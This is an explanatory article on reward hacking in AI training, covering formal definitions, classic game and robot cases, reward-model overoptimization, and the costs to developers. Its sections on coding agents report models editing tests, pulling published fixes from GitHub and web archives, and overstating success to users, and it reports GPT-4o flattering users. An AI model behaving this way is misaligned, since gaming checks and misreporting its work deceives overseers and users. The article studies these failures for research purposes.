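# Reward hacking as an obstacle to AI progress: where it slows capability gains and how developers respond

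## What reward hacking is and how it can hold up progress

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score on a reward or test without doing the task its designer intended. For example, a coding program asked to fix a bug might instead edit the test that detects it. Older work often calls this specification gaming. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which developers train a system by scoring its behaviour instead of showing it the right behaviour to copy. Companies that build large language models now rely on reinforcement learning for much of their systems' skill at coding, mathematics and office work, so flaws in the scoring can lead to flaws in their products.

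### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text and samples one according to those probabilities.

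Developers use reinforcement learning fairly late in training. They start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. A pretrained model has wide knowledge but doesn't reliably complete tasks. All training after that is called post-training, and reinforcement learning is a growing part of it.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI, drawn from AI developers and the start-ups that sell training tasks to those developers. In the set-up they describe, the developer puts the model in an environment, which is a task plus its files, tools and scoring code. An environment for bug-fixing might contain a copy of a software project with some failing tests. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it stops, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier, which is any automatic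 check that turns an attempt into a reward, then runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail.

Some common algorithms compare a batch of rollouts on the same task and shift the policy towards those that scored better. When every rollout gets the same score, there is nothing to learn from, which is why several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries. If a task is too hard for the model, a cheat that turns up once in 64 rollouts may be the only attempt that earns any reward, and the whole update then pushes the policy towards it.

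The true objective is what the developer wants, such as code that works and that another engineer can maintain. Nobody can measure that in full, so training uses a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. Passing tests stand in for working code, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, an example from Rogero (2026), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. In their terms, hacking happens when training makes outputs that maximise r̃ more likely while r\* gets worse.

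The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Researchers trace the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. According to Wang and colleagues, outputs that score higher are mostly better early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and the link between score and quality breaks down.

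### The formal definition

How good would a proxy have to be before a developer could optimise it safely? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned that into a mathematical question. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

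J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Suppose a coding model gets 100 bug reports. The proxy reward is the number of bugs for which its code passes the tests, and the true reward is the number it really fixes. An honest policy passes on 60 and fixes 55. A cheating policy, which writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, passes on 90 and fixes 20. Switching from the honest policy to the cheating one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable. Now suppose a skilled policy passes on 75 and fixes 70. Training might move the model from the honest policy to the skilled one, which would raise both rewards. The rewards would still be hackable, because the definition requires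 only that some switch between policies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

The main theorem says that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same score) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). Stochastic policies are those that may choose their actions by chance, as language models do. A proxy that leaves out anything the developer values, but still gives some policies different scores, is therefore hackable.

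Skalse and colleagues' running example, a cleaning robot, shows how randomness can make a proxy hackable. The true reward is one point for each clean room among the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for the kitchen at worst. This guarantee fails if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earning an average of 1.9 true points and 0.9 proxy points. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the small gain there raises the proxy score to 1, while the loss of the kitchen lowers the true reward to 1.

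The general argument uses the same freedom. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Tossing a weighted coin at the start to decide which of these two to follow gives a range of mixtures, from worst to best, as the weight varies. Any other policy scores the same as the mixture at some point α on this scale under the first reward, and at some point β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat that policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, making the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A longer proof covers policies that choose afresh at each step, and sets restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Finite sets of policies do allow other unhackable pairs, but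 as Skalse explained in a later post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, these essentially come from changing a reward very slightly, which is little help in practice.

This theorem rules out a simplified proxy that is safe by construction. How often training finds a policy that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and how much true reward is lost, has to be found by experiment. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, cites the theorem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) when calling reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization" towards an imperfect objective. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, and Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward disagree about which of two policies is better, however small the difference.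 The disagreement can also be harmless, as when a policy that training would never find scores badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true reward (their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes).

### Hacking and its neighbours

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two sources of reward hacking, flawed rewards and environments that leave too much open, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. A reward for the number of passed tests is flawed if deleting the failing tests improves it, and the developer needs a different reward. If the test suite is sound but the project folder also contains the finished solution, the environment is leaky, and the developer needs to remove the solution from the folder.

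Reward hacking differs from honest error. A model that tries to fix a bug and fails will usually fail the tests and earn nothing, but sometimes the tests are too weak to catch the mistake. The result is a false positive, the general term for a wrong or illegitimate attempt that a verifier accepts. *The Verification Horizon* treats hacking as a special case in which the agent exploits an opening, for example by fetching the original fix from the internet, whereas an ordinary false positive arises passively from weak tests. The training update reinforces both. A model can also hack without knowing that it is breaking a rule. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, what matters for measurement is that the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

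Scores can also rise through contamination, when a model has seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. Such a model is recalling what it saw in training rather than taking an unintended route during the test.

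Sources use the term "contamination" differently. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use "solution contamination" for a model looking up the answer during a test, and they count it as cheating. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents have to train other models, includes data contamination under reward hacking. This makes sense because the agent's task is to make another model better, and feeding that model the test data is a shortcut. A workable distinction is whether a model learned the answers before its own test or obtained them during it.

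*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. The term describes what drives a model's behaviour, so a model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking. An agent in a boat-racing game, for example, circled for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no notion of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking without hacking. If its grader rewards exactly what the developers want, it will do the task as asked, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that aims at the task itself.

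### Five costs to progress

Hacking can hold up the development of more capable systems in at least five ways.

- Training teaches the shortcut instead of the skill. In software-repair tasks that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, agents obtained a published fix from outside the task and built their patch from it, which can earn the full reward without showing that the model could have worked out the repair.
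- Compute goes into runs that developers must discard. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 of compute per training task, more than the $200 to $2,000 that a task usually costs to buy, and a grader that turns out to be broken can waste all of it.
- Scores stop guiding research decisions. When the coding-tool company Cursor closed off leaked answers on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, one model lost 20.7 points and another less than 1, so the ordinary scores were a poor basis for choosing between them.
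- Engineers spend their time repairing rewards. At the AI company Poolside, Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe removing solutions from the stored history of test projects, only to find agents looking for them on GitHub and then in web archives and package registries.
- The finished model is less useful. Rogero relays a study by the research group Transluce of real coding sessions, in which agents often told their users that a task had gone better than it had.

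Even a successful defence against reward hacking takes work, which is easy to miss because a training run that shows no cheating at the end may have needed a good deal of repair along the way. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model across 147 environments and devotes an appendix to auditing and hardening them. The hacks it lists include lookup tables and recoverable solutions.

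### What would show a slowdown

Knowing that models cheat is little help in judging how much cheating slows progress. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past evaluation logs and found successful cheats in 0.1% to 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheat. These rates are lower bounds, and they don't establish whether the models would have been any better without cheating. A model may learn a shortcut on some tasks and the real skill on the others.

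Reward hacking slows progress when it lowers performance on the true objective for the same effort. To show this, a researcher needs to train the same starting model twice with the same compute, once with the hacking left in and once with it suppressed, and compare the results on a measure of the true objective that the hacks can't inflate. Effort also includes engineers' hours, though published comparisons rarely count them.

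*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar case. The Qwen Team trained a model, Qwen-Turbo, on bug-fixing tasks with test results as the reward. In a second run, they added a monitor that inspected each rollout and penalised suspicious shortcuts. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and its first row is the sum of the other two rows.

| Share of attempts | No monitor | With monitor |
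|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Pass with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Pass without one (clean resolved rate) | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The unmonitored model scores almost 8 points higher than the monitored one on the tests, but its rate of clean passes, meaning passes without a shortcut, is 20 points lower. That rate fell sharply late in training, so the extra compute was doing harm. The 20-point gap probably overstates the lost skill, because it counts every task passed by a shortcut as a failure, and the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without one. The same monitor was used both in training and to count clean passes, so any shortcut it misses is counted as a clean pass. Testing both models with every known shortcut closed would give a fairer comparison.

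*SimHack* (2026) uses data from 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming puzzles to predict when a planned run will start to hack. Using those predictions to change the choice of training tasks delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%, and task performance improved. This is evidence from small experiments that reward hacking can hold back capability gains.

Nobody can rerun a whole laboratory's year of research with better rewards, so no such comparison exists at that scale. Any estimate of reward hacking's effect on the field has to extrapolate from paired runs like these and from what developers disclose about wasted compute and repair work.

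## Hand-written rewards in games, simulators and robots

Before language models, most reinforcement learning research used video games and simulators, and some used physical robots. Researchers usually wrote the reward function by hand, as a formula or short program that turned the state of the game or robot into a number. This was hard to do well, and a small mistake could ruin a training run.

### The boat and the brick

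The best-known mistake involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI had put in an internal benchmark for racing agents. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward getting round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just after they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

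OpenAI had used the game's own score as the reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wrote their own reward for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. A sparse reward, which was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, failed because random movements almost never stack a brick, so the agent had nothing to learn from. The team kept the reward of 1 for stacking the brick and added partial rewards of 0.125 for reaching it and 0.25 for lifting it, plus terms that grew smoothly as the arm got closer.

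The agent was supposed to earn the lifting reward only by holding the brick in the air. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) reports that one version of the program mistakenly measured the brick's height from its bottom face. Tipping the brick over raises that face, so the agent flipped the brick and collected the reward. In other versions, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, or kept holding it because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

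Popov and colleagues trained a policy that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found that the sparse reward was enough, without the partial rewards, if each attempt started somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Learning then took the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. However, this method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator first.

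### How much of the trouble was reward hacking

Irpan, who worked in robotics, wrote the 2018 essay to explain why reinforcement learning kept disappointing people who tried it. Much of it is about rewards. Irpan didn't know how much time had gone into designing the brick-stacking reward, but guessed "a lot" from the number of terms and coefficients.

Irpan's essay retells a secondhand story about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. The researchers first rewarded it for how far the nail went in, and it punched the nail with its own limbs. After they added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained it, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. The essay also describes a Salesforce project that trained a text summariser on ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries. The model got the highest score but wrote bad summaries, and Salesforce used a different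 one.

These problems wasted time and work, but Irpan calls reward hacking the exception and says that agents more often get stuck on a poor solution even though the reward is fine. One simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for forward speed, learned to move on its back, probably because it had found an early trick that worked and stopped exploring. Irpan also complains about how much practice the algorithms needed. A leading Atari system took about 83 hours of play to reach a level that most people reach in minutes. Bad rewards were therefore one obstacle among several, and nobody has measured how much of the delay they caused.

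### Why bonuses for progress backfire

Adding rewards for partial progress, called reward shaping, speeds up learning but can also change which behaviour scores best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

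Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example of the problem. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. Stepping forward and then back therefore costs 2 points and earns 3, a net gain of 1. With no time limit, an agent can always earn more by repeating these two moves, so it should never finish.

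Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that scores how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In the example, let γ be 1, which means no discounting, and let Φ be 0 at the goal, −3 one move away and −6 two moves away. Stepping forward from −6 to −3 still earns a bonus of 3, but stepping back now brings a penalty of 3.

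| Points, including the cost of moving | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward | +2 | +2 |
| Step back | −1 | −4 |
| Whole lap | +1 | −2 |

The bonuses on the lap sum to zero, leaving only the 2-point penalty for the moves. Bonuses sum to zero on any loop, however long, because they add each state's potential on arrival and subtract it on departure.

The argument with discounting is similar. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding up the bonuses along a route cancels every potential except the one at the start, so the new total is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Without discounting, the proof works only if every attempt eventually ends and Φ is zero at the end.

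Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better initial guesses of its actions' values. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which is what the agent is trying to learn, so designing a good one still takes knowledge of the task.

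The theorem doesn't help if the original reward is wrong, because adding F preserves whichever policy was best under that reward, even one that circles a lagoon. In CoastRunners, OpenAI trained the agent on the game's score, with no separate reward for finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the game's targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, which suggests that making it potential-based would have worked, but someone would first have had to add a reward for finishing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, as the robot on its back shows.

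### Bigger networks, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents cope better with flawed rewards in four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared each with a true reward. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced the intended measure with a different one, such as average speed instead of commute time, or monitored only part of the road. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

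The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and its proxy reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but it also lengthened the average commute because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

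Reward hacking directly held back capability here, since the researchers trained a larger network and got a worse traffic controller. Tests on small networks would have given little warning. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rose together would not have given much warning either, because they did in most of the harmful cases. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

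The researchers built these proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Four of the proxies still did no harm as the networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points in the actual game. It is also debatable whether the insulin case counts as a failure. The proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, a trade many patients would call better care.

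### Tuning by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the mistakes experts make by accident, unlike the deliberate ones in Pan and colleagues' study. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, spend an hour on a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should spend as many steps as possible fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and assigned a reward value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

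A sparse reward for being fed would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added shaping. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under 53% of the submitted rewards failed the task. Most participants had rated how good each state was. One gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. This reward repeats the mistake in the bicycle example, because the agent collects the points at every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up.

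The study also found that people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, while the submitted one scored 1,031. Participants may simply have chosen badly, which this test can't distinguish from overfitting, but the team's computer experiments suggest overfitting. The team ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the task, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

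Rewards this sensitive make research results hard to trust. If a team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm and then runs an older algorithm on the same reward, the new one may do better only because the reward was tuned for it. However, Hungry Thirsty is one toy task, and a real project would get much more than an hour.

### Letting a language model write the reward

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Feedback also suits tasks like a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the backflip to show how difficult reward design can be. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two clips looked better and training a reward model on their answers. Agents can hack learned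 rewards too. Pan and colleagues mention an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth in the game Pong instead of winning the point.

A more recent approach keeps the reward as code but has a language model write it. In Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, the model writes many reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and an evolutionary search builds on the best. The *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that one GPT-4-based method matches or beats human experts on many robotics tasks, but that the first code it produces may be buggy.

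Did this reduce the work? Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, point out that Eureka needs a fitness metric, a number that measures how well each trained agent did the task. Designing that number can be as hard as designing the reward. Their own system, for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, does without one:

1. A language model writes a batch of reward functions from a short description of the goal.
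2. A filter drops those that disagree most with preferences collected in earlier rounds.
3. The system trains an agent on each remaining reward.
4. A second model, which can interpret video, compares the agents in pairs and picks the best.
5. A person comments on the winner, and the next round starts from there.

The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. This is good evidence that the method saves expert time, although the experiments used one car on one track. The team still had to give feedback and make sure that the variables they showed the model had clear names and comments. A full training run also still takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and even the shortened runs for testing candidates took a fifth as long.

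Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RF-Agent* that earlier systems of this kind brought only limited improvements on complex control tasks, because they searched inefficiently and made poor use of past training results. Their system organises the attempts as a tree, so that the language model can return to a promising earlier reward and try a different change.

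## Reward models, AI judges and user ratings

Developers can't write a formula for a helpful answer or a good-looking web page, and automatic tests cover only part of what people want from a language model. For the rest, people or other models have to supply the score. A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to predict how good an answer is. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers. Some companies also train on their customers' ratings and behaviour. These methods can reward good work that a hand-written rule would miss, but they make mistakes, and a model trained for a long time tends to learn to exploit them.

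### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model usually starts from comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. The network gives each answer a score, r̂, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into the chance that the person picks y:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)])).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network so that it gives the choices people made the highest probability it can. After that, the network can score new answers without a person.

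The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, so the usual objective includes a penalty for straying:

expected reward − β × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the policy makes its typical answers ten times as likely as the starting model did, the KL divergence is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

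The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the reward model's score for that answer, and then rescales. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives this solution in slightly different notation. If one answer scores a point more than another, its odds against the other go up by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With β that low, even a small error in the reward model can dominate the policy.

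### Where further training starts to hurt

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on how much training against a reward model is too much. Measuring true quality throughout a training run would have required a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies.

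They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Both ways, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Training past this peak is called overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

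- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

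The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

For a reinforcement learning run with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.48.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
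|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the run in the table peaked at step 1,000, it would lose a quarter of its gain by about step 1,800 and all of it by about step 2,700, while a developer watching only the proxy score would see steady progress. Whatever numbers are chosen, the formula returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance.

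For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from a larger batch would use more compute and give a worse answer.

Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly comes from the policy producing kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, for example, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, then an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 3 points better than average. A higher score therefore still means a better answer on average.

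A larger policy didn't make overoptimization worse. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. In the traffic and video-game experiments of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks did more damage under some flawed rewards. A comparison of two sizes is limited evidence, though, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

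### What the countermeasures cost

The KL penalty is popular, but in Gao and colleagues' runs it did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It only kept the policy from moving as far, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can prevent damage but can't raise the highest gold score the policy can reach, and a heavy penalty stops the policy before it gets there.

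Early stopping needs no change to the objective, but the developer has to know when to stop. The proxy score keeps rising after output quality peaks, so finding the peak takes regular checks by people or a better judge, which reward models were meant to avoid.

Larger reward models raise the peak gold score. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 would move the peak from a distance of 4.48 to 6.4 and raise the best gold score from 1.79 to 2.24. Larger reward models also need more compute, because they have to score every rollout.

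Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by using the lowest, so that one model's mistake isn't enough to earn a high reward. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which this helped. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes, and combining them doesn't remove a mistake they all make.

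More preference data also helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance, and that more data improved it from there. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

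The study's explanation is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a policy trained on them can't do better than picking the best of those answers. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of N answers grows only with the square root of log N. Ten times as many comparisons therefore gives a modest improvement, and the next tenfold increase gives slightly less. The theory also gives a rule for early stopping, in which the allowed KL divergence grows in line with log M. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well as its square root. The study used best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning instead of training a policy.

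Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Adding a correction for length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

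The most promising countermeasure is collecting fresh data. The developer pauses training, collects new comparisons of the policy's current answers, trains a new reward model and resumes. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. In the worked example, splitting the run into two rounds would raise the score at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.0. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Each new round also requires paying for another set of human judgements.

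### When more data stopped helping

ByteDance's Seed team ran into these limits when it tried to scale up preference training. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million. The resulting model scored 37.7 on their tests, the same as with the original million. Its scores had peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

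The team looked at how its reward model had scored answers to the new prompts. The model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Answers to about 90% of the prompts scored above 0.5, which suggested that the policy was nearly always beating the reference. But when people read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

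How long training kept helping depended on the kind of reward:

- On tasks with automatic checks, such as running code against tests, scores improved to the end of training. (DeepSeek relied on checks of this kind for its R1 model.)
- With a reward model that compared answers with a known correct solution, scores improved until about step 2,800.
- With a reward model that had no correct solution to refer to, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

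The tasks also differed, since creative writing has no correct solution. The kind of reward may therefore not explain the whole difference.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, because they considered these harder to hack, and trained first on code, then mathematics, then everything else. Overall test scores rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points compared with training on the original prompts. The larger model, which had about 150 billion parameters, improved from 64.4 to 67.6 in human evaluations. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse.

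So most of the five million prompts were useless or harmful with the team's reward. This is some of the clearest evidence that reward hacking can limit what a developer gets from more data. The policy's answers also became less varied during training, and the team believed this held back improvement even when fresh reward models kept hacking low. The low-scoring prompts were also harder, which may have helped regardless of hacking.

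### Flattery, goblins and broken tool calls

Hacking of learned rewards has also affected released products. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

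OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside memory changes and newer training data. Each change had looked good on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably pushed the model further toward agreeing with users. OpenAI didn't publish a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

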